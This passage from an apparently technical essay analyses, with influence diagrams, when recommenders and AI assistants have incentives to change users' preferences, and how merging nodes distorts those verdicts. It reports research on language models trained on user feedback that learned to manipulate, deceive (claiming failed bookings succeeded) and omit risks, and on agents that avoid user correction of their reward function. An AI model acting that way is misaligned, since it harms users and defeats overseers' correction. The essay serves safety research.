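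These percentages depend on treating random recommendations as safe. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the metric will also penalise some harmless changes. The simulated users followed a model from earlier research. The researchers noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

They also propose a way to estimate the effects of a recommender before anyone uses it. They train a neural network on past interactions to infer users' changing preferences from their choices, then use it to simulate the same users with a new recommender. In their tests, the simulation predicted preference changes almost as well as one that used the true rules behind those changes. The method needs a correct account of how preferences lead to choices, and past data varied enough to include recommendations like those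 the new recommender will make.

Penalising a recommender for changing users' preferences makes its score depend on their later preferences, so the diagram now has a path from the posts through those preferences to a utility. Carey notes that this kind of penalty creates a control incentive, because the agent gains by keeping the variable close to its baseline. The recommender that disturbed preferences least in Carroll's comparison can therefore have a control incentive on them, even though the more disruptive myopic recommender has none.

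Carey suggests that removing the control incentive suits an operator who wants the system not to manipulate people but is happy for them to discover new interests. A penalty suits an operator who also wants the system to resist other influences, such as political content creators who try to make users more extreme. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the first approach because a system with an incentive to preserve people's preferences might also obstruct changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

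Harmful effects also appeared in a more recent simulation of recommenders that learn from one recommendation at a time. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) uses bandits that score 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when they reject it. The simulated users weigh habit against planning, and can suffer bad after-effects from long sessions. The researchers simulated each type of user 200 times, for 100,000 steps.

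Users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interests, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Adding a second module, which scores 1 when users avoid content and −1 for prolonged use, made behaviour more balanced, but many users eventually left. Training both modules on every interaction made balanced use more stable and substantially reduced addiction-like behaviour.

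Livella and colleagues built the risk of long sessions and their after-effects into the environment, much as Krueger's team built in changing interests. They also didn't test a recommender that plans over many rounds, so their results don't show how much worse these users would have done with one.

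## An assistant whose user's preferences shift between requests

The operator of an AI assistant usually wants it to do what the user prefers, whereas a recommender that maximises clicks can succeed whatever its users prefer. The assistant's task becomes difficult when the user's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow both requests, and its own behaviour between them may have helped to change her mind.

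Ideally, the assistant would respond to Alice's preferences and have no reason to change them. In an influence diagram, this means it has a response incentive on her preferences but no control incentive. The simplest diagram of an assistant gives this result, but it would give the same result for a manipulative assistant.

### Preferences as a fixed input

The simplest diagram reuses the fixed-user diagram, with Alice's request as the signal of her preferences. It rules out a control incentive only because the modeller left out the arrow from the assistant's action to those preferences, and it would do so regardless of how the assistant actually works.

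Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version with several steps, which they call direct learning. The user's true preferences never change, and the agent learns about them from data that the user provides. They note that such an agent cannot tamper with the preferences "by definition". It can still have a control incentive on the data, since better information helps it choose later actions. They warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get that information. A diagram with fixed user preferences can therefore show an incentive for this kind of behaviour, but it cannot show an incentive to change the preferences.

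### A decision process in which preferences change

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible preferences $\Theta$. At time $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the user has preferences $\theta_t$, and the assistant takes action $a_t$. One transition function then governs both the world and the user:

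$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

They use $\theta$ for anything in the user's mind that affects how the user rates what happens, including beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the rating that a user with preferences $\theta$ would give to a step. The user may have different preferences when the step occurs, so $R_\theta$ can apply Alice's Monday preferences to what the assistant does on Friday.

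This means that the process has no best policy until someone chooses whose ratings count. Over $H$ steps, three natural totals are:

- real-time reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which uses the preferences held at each moment;
- initial reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which uses the preferences the user started with;
- final reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which uses the preferences the user ends up with.

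Carroll and colleagues match these totals to existing practices, though each match needs simplifying assumptions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning resembles the first, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time. Fitting a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising for it resembles the second. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles the third, because people rate the answers after reading them.

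A modeller who merges the user's preferences into the state of the world still makes the choice implicitly, because the most natural reading of the merged model, according to Carroll and colleagues, is real-time reward. Like the merged "user state" node, this model would also admit a control incentive for harmless reasons, since an assistant's job is to change the state of the world.

### Three ways to score two rounds

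Two rounds, $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, are enough to compare the three totals. The arrows common to all of them are:

- $s_t \to a_t$ and $\theta_t \to a_t$: the assistant sees the current situation and the user's current preferences, and it remembers earlier rounds;
- from $s_t$, $\theta_t$ and $a_t$ to both $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$: the world and the user change together;
- from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ to the utility node $r_t$.

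Each $r_t$ also has an arrow from the preferences used for scoring, and the three diagrams differ only in which preferences those are. The verdicts below come from applying the single-decision criteria to Carroll and colleagues' model, one action at a time, with the rule for the other action held fixed. Carroll and colleagues don't give these verdicts themselves.

With real-time reward, $\theta_1$ determines how the second round is scored, which creates the path $a_0 \to \theta_1 \to r_1$. The first action therefore admits a control incentive on the user's next preferences. Of the user's preferences, the second action can change only $\theta_2$, and no reward depends on $\theta_2$.

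With final reward, the user's preferences $\theta_2$ determine the score for both rounds. The first action affects $\theta_2$ through $\theta_1$, and the second affects it directly. The last action therefore has a control incentive on $\theta_2$, whereas the last post in the three-round recommender had no control incentive on any preference. The assistant can raise the rating of finished work by changing the user's preferences.

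With initial reward, $\theta_0$ does all the scoring, and the assistant cannot change it. No arrow runs from $\theta_1$ to a utility node. But there is still the path

$$a_0 \to \theta_1 \to s_2 \to r_1,$$

because people act on their preferences. A user who comes to want different things will do different things, and the initial preferences then rate the results.

The first action admits a response incentive on $\theta_0$ under all three totals. The table gives the other possible incentives.

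| Preferences that do the scoring | First action: control incentive on $\theta_1$ | Second action: response incentive on $\theta_1$ | Second action: control incentive on $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Yes, directly | Yes | No |
| The initial ones | Only through what the user does next | Only to predict what the user will do next | No |
| The final ones | Yes, through $\theta_2$ | Yes | Yes |

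In the second row, both incentives depend on the arrow from $\theta_1$ to $s_2$. Without it, the assistant would lose nothing by ignoring the user's new preferences when choosing its second action. It would then have no reason to change those preferences, but also no reason to notice that they had changed.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the indirect path with *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. A robot helps a human player make soups, which are worth 25 points each and need three onions and one plate. The player also enjoys some jobs more than others, and gets $\theta$ extra points for delivering an onion and $1 - \theta$ for delivering a plate. Delivering an onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0, so doing a job makes the player like it more.

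Suppose the player starts at $\theta = 0$, enjoying only plates, and wanders into a corner of the kitchen where there are onions. Carrying one back would help the score. But delivering it would move $\theta$ to 1/2, and the player would then spend more time on onions, which are worth nothing extra under the initial preferences. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore gains by blocking the player's way to the pot. A robot that maximises real-time reward has the opposite incentive. It might block the plates until the player gives up and learns to enjoy onions, because each soup needs three of them. Both robots have a control incentive on the player's preferences, but the diagram doesn't show in which direction each robot will change them.

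Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, looks similar, but the change in preferences is a side effect. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that maximises initial reward encourages him to become and remain a poet, even though once he is one he rates his life at −10 per step. His new aversion to poetry earns the assistant no reward; it results from helping him become what his earlier self wanted to be.

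Carroll and colleagues count both examples as incentives for influence. They define an objective as creating such an incentive if every optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would have if the assistant had done nothing. They acknowledge that this definition includes accidental side effects, which makes the concept closer to Carey's impact incentive than to a control incentive.

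### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a single external state, so everything that changes is in the user's mind. At each step the assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings are:

| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
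| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and we score the assistant by real-time reward. Doing nothing for $H$ steps gives a total reward of $10H$. Showing conspiracies at every step gives $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing is therefore better over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing conspiracies is better over three (100 versus 30).

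The totals for three steps depend heavily on who does the scoring:

| Scoring | Do nothing | Always show conspiracies | Control incentive on Bob's later beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 | Yes |
| Initial, if Bob starts in his natural state | 30 | −300 | No |
| Initial, if Bob starts as a believer | −300 | 300 | No |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Yes |

A nested counterfactual confirms the first "yes". In it, the assistant shows conspiracies throughout, but at the second step Bob has the beliefs he would have had if the assistant had done nothing at the first. He rates the second step at −100, and the total falls from 100 to −100. If the assistant instead adapted to the unconverted Bob and did nothing for the last two steps, the total would be −80, which still differs from 100.

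With final reward, a single step is enough to give the assistant an incentive to change Bob's preferences. If it shows him conspiracies, he becomes someone who rates that choice at 100, whereas if it does nothing, his preferences stay the same and he rates that choice at 10.

In the third row, the assistant keeps Bob a believer indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. On the causal definition, this is a side effect rather than an attempt to control what he thinks, though the effect on Bob is the same either way. The initial Bob likes the assistant showing conspiracies, and his later beliefs don't affect the score. Because there is only one external state, those beliefs can't change what happens in the world either.

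Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and energised Diana rates it at 100. The diagram and the control incentive are unchanged, but many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracies. An incentive analysis can show whether an assistant would gain by changing someone, but not whether the change would be legitimate.

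Real-time reward can also favour a change that nobody wants. In another example, the user, whether influenced or not, rates doing nothing 5 points above being influenced. But the influenced user rates everything 20 points higher, so doing nothing is worth 5 before the change and 25 after it. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the user and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, because the change raises the user's ratings.

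Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either favours undesirable influence in some examples or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the user rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is doing nothing.

### An assistant that follows its current model of the user

An assistant can also keep a model of its user, update it between requests, and plan with the latest version. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step $k$, the agent scores all future states with the reward function it has now:

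$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Here $\Theta_k$ is the agent's reward function at step $k$, and $m$ is the last step. For an assistant, the reward function would be its current model of the user.

Each update can change the plan. On Monday the assistant may plan a week of salads for Alice, only to order burgers on Tuesday because her preferences have changed. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to handle this:

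1. It takes into account that its later actions will follow later reward functions. They call this agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency.
2. It plans as if it would go on using today's reward function for every later action. They call this agent TI-ignoring.

For the first agent, the diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1,$$

where $R_3^1$ is the reward for the third state according to the first reward function. The agent can have a control incentive on its next reward function, because that function determines its next action. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the only such goal is to keep the reward function as it is. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, it must carry no information about how the world will change, and rewards must depend only on states.

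For the TI-ignoring agent, $\Theta_2$ has no path to the rewards that count at the first step, so the agent has no control incentive on $\Theta_2$. This result depends only on the first and third assumptions.

The example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds.

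The first agent treats a correction as a threat to its present goals, so it would be an uncooperative assistant. But Everitt and colleagues don't think the second is always better, because the first would also protect its reward function from accidents. They suggest that the learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent an operator gets. Some variants of SARSA, which estimates an action's value from what the agent will actually do next, may be TI-considering, while Q-learning may be TI-ignoring.

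### Why the two decisions need separate agents

Everitt and colleagues draw the TI-considering agent with a multi-agent diagram, where each action belongs to a different agent with its own utility. Giving both actions to one agent changes the conclusion, so the separate agents are needed even though they seem excessive for a single assistant.

In an invented example, Alice wants salads on Monday and has a 50% chance of wanting burgers by Tuesday. The assistant can leave her alone, praise salads, which guarantees that she still prefers them on Tuesday, or praise burgers, which guarantees that she switches. Either kind of praise annoys her slightly, which subtracts 0.1 points. On Tuesday the assistant orders her lunch. If she still prefers salads, she rates a salad at 1 and a burger at 0, and if she now prefers burgers, she rates a burger at 2 and a salad at 0.

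| Monday's action | Separate agents | One agent, Monday's preferences score both days | One agent, each day's preferences score that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0.5 | **1.0** | 1.5 |
| Praise salads | **0.9** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Praise burgers | −0.1 | 0.9 | **1.9** |

In the first column, Monday's assistant judges lunch by Alice's Monday preferences but expects Tuesday's assistant to order whatever she wants by then. Monday's assistant therefore praises salads to stop her from changing her mind.

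In the second column, one agent makes both choices to suit Monday's Alice. It can order a salad on Tuesday whatever she wants then, so it gains nothing by influencing her. The TI-ignoring assistant plans this way, but when Tuesday comes, it will abandon the plan and order a burger if Alice wants one.

In the third column, one agent adds up the scores Alice gives each day. It praises burgers because Alice gives higher scores when she loves burgers.

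Alice and her lunch are the same in every column. Merging the two decisions forces the modeller to choose a single utility for both. One choice removes the incentive to preserve Alice's preferences, and the other turns it into an incentive to change them. A merged node can represent two decisions faithfully only if they share a utility, and these two decisions have different utilities.

The second column also depends on the first of the three assumptions, that the reward function affects nothing except the agent's own actions. That may be reasonable for a file in which an assistant stores its model of Alice, but it is much less plausible for her actual preferences, because Alice can buy her own lunch. Suppose she does so on a fraction $q$ of Tuesdays. Leaving her alone is then worth $1 - 0.5q$ according to Monday's preferences, while praising salads is still worth 0.9. If she buys her own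 lunch on more than one Tuesday in five, even the TI-ignoring assistant praises salads. This is the same indirect path as in *Overcooked*, because Alice's changed preferences alter what she does.

Updating the assistant's model of a user's preferences still helps after those preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues note that an assistant that replans at every step using the user's current preferences is essentially the TI-ignoring agent. It still urges Derek to become a poet but stops once he hates it, whereas an assistant that scores everything by his initial preferences keeps urging him.

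### Experiments on language-model assistants

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. In most settings the model behaved well before training but began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest.

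Such targeting shows that the model responded to its users' traits, but it is weaker evidence that the model had an incentive to change those traits. The users in the therapy conversations already had a strong desire and rewarded the model for supporting it, so the model could earn a high rating without changing what they wanted.

Another set of conversations comes closer to a control incentive. Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then chose and continued the conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The trained model left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. As in a step-by-step diagram, the path runs from the advice through the user's choice to the later ratings. Williams and colleagues built this path into the simulation and describe the set-up as unrealistic.

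Several studies examine assistants that remember earlier sessions. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. It reports that the memory systems made the models more sycophantic than giving them the earlier chat history did, and that the step which extracts memories from a conversation was a substantial cause. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes how a remembered opinion can distort later answers even when the user doesn't mention it again. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) starts one step earlier, when an agent accepts a user's claim and writes it into its own notes. A later session that cannot see the original conversation then relies on the note.

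These studies trace influence from the user to the assistant. In a diagram, the path runs from what the user once said, through the stored memory, to a later answer. A response incentive needs this kind of path. The tests show assistants responding to old opinions when they should follow the evidence. They don't measure whether the answers change users' preferences, or whether an assistant gains later reward by changing them, so they cannot reveal a control incentive on those preferences. The same is true of *PersistBench* (2026), which measures how long-term memories distort individual responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' own judgements of how an assistant should use its memory, but also one response at a time.

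The smoking conversations contain the right path, but comparing the model before and after training doesn't show why the advice changed. A reply that leaves out the risks might please users immediately, in which case the extra smoking would be a side effect. Behaviour after training is also only indirect evidence of the model's intention, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines it.

A second training run could help tell the explanations apart. The simulated users would hear the model's advice and rate it as before, but their later ratings would be based on the choice they would have made after neutral advice. If the model no longer learned to leave out the risks, the original training had rewarded the effect on users' choices. If it still learned to leave them out just as much, the extra smoking was a side effect of replies that users liked anyway.

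## When rounds can be merged without changing the verdict

The errors caused by merging rounds have depended on what the modeller merged. Merging preferences made the diagram show a control incentive that the myopic recommender doesn't have. Merging posts into sessions hid a control incentive on the user's mid-session opinions. Merging an assistant's two decisions forced the modeller to choose one utility for both. Merging clicks removed the only difference between a myopic recommender and one that maximises total clicks.

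A few general rules predict these errors. They follow from applying the published criteria to one decision at a time while holding the policies for the other decisions fixed, though the rules themselves are not published theorems.

Carey proves that the control criterion also works for a set of variables, where the directed path must pass through at least one member. A merge is therefore safe for control incentives if the merged node gets the same verdict as the set it replaces.

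### Merging preferences can invent a control incentive

When a modeller merges several preference nodes into one node $P$, arrows between the old nodes disappear, and all their other arrows now start or end at $P$. If a path ran from a decision through one of the old nodes to a reward, a path now runs from that decision through $P$ to the same reward. This kind of merge therefore can't hide a possible control incentive, although deleting an arrow afterwards to break a cycle can hide one.

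But merging can add a control incentive that the step-by-step diagram doesn't have. A path leads from the decision to $P$ if the decision affects any of the merged preferences, and a path leads from $P$ to a reward if any of them affects that reward, even if it's a different preference. The merge may have joined an arrow into a late preference to an arrow out of an early one.

This does not happen if every preference node that the decision affects itself leads to a reward that counts towards that decision. The merged node's "yes" is then correct for each preference the decision can change. If only some of those preferences lead to a counted reward, the "yes" is correct for the set as a whole but not for every preference in it, and if none of them do, any "yes" is false.

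The table applies this test to the earlier cases, merging all of a user's preferences into one node each time.

| System and decision | Do the preferences it affects lead to a counted reward? | Merged verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-maximiser, first of three posts | All do | Yes | Yes |
| Click-maximiser, last post, with a node for preferences after the session | None does | Yes | No |
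| Myopic recommender, first post | None does | Yes | No |
| Recommender scored on original opinions, one session | None does | Yes | No |
| The same recommender with a refreshed model, first of two sessions added together | Some do | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant scored by preferences at each moment, last action | None does | Yes | No |
| Assistant scored by final preferences, last action | All do | Yes | Yes |

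The merged verdict is "yes" in every row, so it doesn't help an operator choose between these designs. For example, it doesn't distinguish the recommender scored on original opinions, whose redesign works for one session, from the version with a refreshed model, whose redesign fails.

Merging can also change verdicts on nodes that the modeller did not merge. In the three-round recommender, merging the preferences creates a path from the second post through $P$ to the first signal, then to the first post and its click. The second post now seems to have a control incentive on a signal that the recommender received before choosing that post.

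### Merging decisions and rewards

Merging posts can hide a control incentive even if every arrow survives. Suppose that the user's opinion affects clicks only by changing which post the recommender picks next:

$$A_1 \to P_2 \to O_2 \to A_2 \to C_2.$$

If the modeller merges the two posts, this route goes from the posts to the opinion, to the signal, back to the posts and on to the clicks. It visits the posts twice, so it is no longer a path and the criterion does not count it. The policy-node diagram avoids this problem by adding a node for the policy and keeping the posts separate. If every post counts towards the same total, the policy node admits a control incentive on a preference exactly when at least one post does.

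Merging rewards doesn't affect control verdicts if every decision is made to maximise the same rewards, as the click-maximiser's choices of post are, but it can still create a false response incentive. Suppose that a user's mood starts afresh each day and affects only that day's clicks. A record of Monday's mood is then useless to a recommender choosing Tuesday's post. But if one node holds the clicks for both days, the record is evidence about that node, which Tuesday's post also affects. Under the response test, the record is therefore possibly useful, even though it is informative only about Monday's clicks, which the recommender can no longer change.

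### Which merges create a cycle

Merging a set of nodes creates a cycle exactly when a directed path leaves the set and comes back. Merging turns such a path into a cycle because its two ends become the same node. Conversely, any new cycle must pass through the merged node, and splitting that node back into the original nodes gives a path that leaves the set and returns.

When a recommender adapts to its user's preferences and also changes them, the diagram has a path from $P_1$ to the signal, then to the post, and then to $P_2$. The modeller therefore can't merge $P_1$ and $P_2$, the user's preferences before and after the post.

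If a recommender observes the user once and then commits to ten posts, the preferences that follow each post can still be merged into one node, because none of them affects the choice of any post in the batch. The preferences from before the observation need their own node. The before-and-after diagram has these two nodes, so it suits a recommender that chooses a single batch. If the recommender observes the user again after the tenth post and chooses another batch, the diagram needs a third node for the preferences that follow. In general, it needs one preference node for the user's arrival and one for each batch.

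### Response incentives can be hidden or invented

Keeping every arrow doesn't prevent a false "no" for response incentives. Suppose Alice tells her assistant on Monday whether she prefers salads or burgers. By Tuesday there is a 30% chance that she has changed her mind, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. She always opens the menu that matches her current preference. On Tuesday, the assistant sees which menu she opens and then orders her lunch. The order scores 1 if it matches her preference on Tuesday and 0 otherwise.

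An assistant that relies on what Alice said on Monday scores 0.7 on average, and one that uses the menu scores 1. The menu therefore has a response incentive. The detailed diagram allows this because information can travel from the menu back to Tuesday's preference and on to the score. The assistant knows only Monday's preference, and knowing it doesn't block that path.

Merging the two preferences gives a single node with an arrow to the order, because Alice told the assistant Monday's preference, and an arrow to the menu, because Tuesday's preference determines which one she opens. The assistant now seems to observe her preference directly, so the menu seems to add nothing. The test therefore rules out a response incentive on the menu, even though ignoring the menu would lower the assistant's score by 0.3 points. The modeller kept every arrow between the two preferences and the rest of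 the diagram, and the merge created no cycle.

Merging can also cause the opposite error. If Alice's mood each day doesn't depend on her mood the day before, Monday's signal gives no information about Tuesday's mood. But merging the two moods connects Monday's signal to Tuesday's score, so the signal seems useful.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* contains a result that can exclude the first error. Value of information is the difference between the best expected utility with an observation and the best without it, which is 0.3 for Alice's menu. The paper defines a map between diagrams, an ID homomorphism, which preserves positive value of information. Applied to merging, its four conditions are:

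1. Each merged node contains only chance nodes, only decisions or only utilities.
2. Every arrow in the detailed diagram either reappears in the merged one or lies inside a merged node.
3. If a merged decision observes a merged node, every decision inside it must have observed every node inside that one.
4. An arrow must join any two decisions that the modeller merges.

If a merge meets these conditions and leaves the diagram acyclic, any observation that had value in the detailed diagram also has value in the merged one. In a diagram with one decision, the merge also preserves any possible response incentive, because a response incentive needs a directed path to a useful observation, and the merge keeps both the path and the observation's usefulness.

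Alice's merged diagram breaks the third condition because the merged node contains both Monday's preference, which the assistant observed, and Tuesday's, which it did not. The modeller can fix this by adding a node for what Alice said on Monday, between her preference and the assistant's decision. The modeller can then merge the two preferences, because the assistant observes neither of them directly. Alice's statement and the menu become separate evidence about the merged preference, and the menu can have value again.

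The third condition also limits which posts a modeller can merge. If the recommender chose the second post using a signal that arrived after the first, the two choices were based on different information and the posts have to stay separate. Posts in a batch can meet the condition, since the recommender chose them all using the same information.

None of the four conditions excludes a false "yes". The example of Alice's moods meets all of them, and Monday's signal still seems useful.

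### What setting an average preference means

A merged node needs a value as well as arrows. A modeller might set that value to the average of the user's preferences in two rounds. Let $P_t$ be 1 if the user is a panda fan in round $t$ and 0 if not. An average of 0.5 can then mean either $(0,1)$, a user who becomes a fan, or $(1,0)$, a user who stops being one.

The following totals use Holtman's click probabilities, but assume that the user sees both posts whether or not they click on the first.

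| Preferences | Average | Expected clicks: cat, then panda | Expected clicks: two pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If the recommender shows a cat and then a panda, setting the average to 0.5 is ambiguous because it could give either 1.5 or 0.9 clicks. If it shows two pandas, the result is 1.4 clicks either way, so the average is enough. The same merge can work for one policy and fail for another, which is a problem for an incentive analysis that has to compare policies.

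Causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. A coarser model is an abstraction of a finer one if their interventions agree. In the version that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017, a function $\tau$ converts each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one, and a function $\omega$ converts each allowed intervention on the fine model into one on the coarse model. Write $\mathbb{P}^{do(i)}_{\tau(X)}$ for the probabilities of the coarse variables when someone makes intervention $i$ in the fine model and then applies $\tau$, and $\mathbb{P}^{do(\omega(i))}_{Y}$ for the probabilities when someone makes the matching intervention in the coarse model. The consistency condition is that, for every allowed $i$,

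$$\mathbb{P}^{do(i)}_{\tau(X)} = \mathbb{P}^{do(\omega(i))}_{Y}.$$

The condition requires that intervening and then simplifying give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Here, $\tau$ averages the preferences and leaves the clicks unchanged. Setting the preferences to $(0,1)$ and setting them to $(1,0)$ both correspond to setting the average to 0.5. The coarse model can give only one expected number of clicks for that intervention, but the fine model gives 1.5 and 0.9, so the condition fails.

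The condition covers only the interventions the modeller allows. If panda fans never lose interest, every real user with an average of 0.5 is a $(0,1)$ user, so a modeller who allows no intervention that produces $(1,0)$ can use the average safely. Such a model would fit past data perfectly, but could give the wrong answer if something made a user lose interest in pandas. Beckers and Halpern later proposed stricter definitions of abstraction, including one that prevents a convenient choice of probabilities from hiding a mismatch between the models.

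Ambiguity can also hide an actual control incentive. Suppose the first post is always a cat and the second a panda, and the system decides only when to show a documentary that makes the user a panda fan for one round. Showing it before the first post produces preferences $(1,0)$ and 0.9 clicks. Showing it before the second produces $(0,1)$ and 1.5 clicks, so the system shows it late. If the user then had the preferences $(1,0)$ instead, clicks would fall to 0.9. The change in preferences therefore adds 0.6 clicks, and the pair of preferences has a control incentive.

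The average is 0.5 no matter when the system shows the documentary. Replacing it with its value under the other choice changes nothing, so the average has no control incentive. In the coarse model, the whole gain seems to come from a direct effect of the documentary's timing on clicks. The graph still has a path through the average, so a control incentive remains possible, but we can no longer detect the existing one from the numbers.

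A node that stores both preferences as a pair would remove the ambiguity, but in an adaptive recommender it would also bring back the cycle.

### Summary graphs and extended summary graphs

Researchers who study causes in time series, such as weather records, have a similar choice between detailed and merged graphs. Assaad, Devijver and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs*, define three kinds:

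- A full-time causal graph has a node for each variable at each moment.
- A summary causal graph has one node for each variable. It contains an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ if $X$ affects $Y$ after any delay, or at once.
- An extended summary causal graph has two nodes for each variable, one for its past and one for its present. Arrows lead from the past to the present, or between variables in the present.

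The step-by-step diagram resembles a full-time graph, and the collapsed diagram with all its arrows resembles a summary graph. A full-time graph has no cycles, because arrows between different moments always lead forward in time and the researchers assume that arrows within one moment form no cycle. An extended summary graph keeps this order, so it has no cycles either. A summary graph can have cycles because it discards the delays, so "preferences affect today's post" and "today's post affects tomorrow's preferences" become two opposite arrows.

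Different full-time graphs can have the same summary graph. Suppose one myopic recommender is scored on clicks on headlines and another on how long users watch its videos. As before, only a video can change the user's opinion in time to affect its own score. Both recommenders have the same summary graph, in which preferences affect the signal, the signal affects the post, the post affects preferences, and both the post and the preferences affect the reward. But only the video recommender admits a control incentive on its user's preferences, so no test that uses only the summary graph can give the right verdict for both.

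In the extended summary graph, the arrow from posts to preferences runs from the past to the present for headlines, but lies within the present for videos. In the headline graph of a recommender that maximises total clicks, a past post can control present preferences and the present post can respond to them, which matches the verdicts on $P_2$ in the three-round table. But the graph has no arrows between past nodes, so it can't show what the past post responded to.

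The before-and-after diagram uses two preference nodes to separate earlier from later. It keeps one early moment and merges everything that follows, so it suits questions about a decision at the start of a session. An extended summary graph also separates earlier from later, but it keeps one present moment and merges everything before it, so it suits questions about the latest decision.

Two nodes are also enough for estimating effects. Assaad and colleagues prove that an analyst with an extended summary graph can always calculate the total effect of one variable on another from observational data. They prove this for summary graphs only under extra conditions. Both results assume that causal relations stay constant over time and that no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones. The second assumption often fails for recommenders, because the user's unrecorded opinions affect both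 the signal and the clicks.

People still use summary graphs because they are easier to draw. Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier (2022) point out in *Inferring extended summary causal graphs from observational time series* that experts often struggle to say exactly which moment affects which. But Gerhardus, Wahl and colleagues (2023) note in *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory* that causal effects between merged nodes are harder to define and interpret, as the average preference illustrates.

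If the same arrows repeat in every round, a short window can replace the full graph. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) use such a window graph by default in *One Thing Leads to Another*. Two rounds are enough to show every kind of arrow in the three-round recommender, but not its incentives, which also depend on how many rounds of clicks remain. Butler and colleagues also warn that when an effect seems to occur within a single time step, the measurements are often too far apart. A session drawn as one round has the same problem, because the arrow from posts to clicks can include a change of opinion.

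### Leaving nodes out

A modeller can shrink a diagram by leaving nodes out instead of merging them. Gerhardus and colleagues use a standard method that removes a node and reconnects the rest. If the removed node lay between a cause and its effect, an arrow now joins them directly, and if it was a common cause of two nodes, a double-headed arrow joins those two. The method preserves which of the remaining nodes are upstream of which, and which are separated given others. They contribute an algorithm that does this for time series with no beginning or end.

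For control incentives, removing a preference from the diagram has an advantage over merging. Each remaining preference keeps its place before or after every decision and reward, so the verdict on it doesn't change. In the myopic recommender, $P_1$ affects both $P_2$ and the first click, so removing $P_1$ leaves a double-headed arrow between them. This arrow creates no directed path from $P_2$ to that click, so it adds no control incentive.

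To preserve response incentives too, the modeller has to keep the decision, everything the agent observes when making it, and its rewards. For example, removing the signal $O_1$ would leave an arrow from $P_1$ straight to the first post, which would mean that the recommender observes the user's preferences directly. The incentive criteria don't use double-headed arrows, so the modeller should replace each one with a node for the hidden common cause before applying the criteria.

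### Cluster graphs and cyclic models

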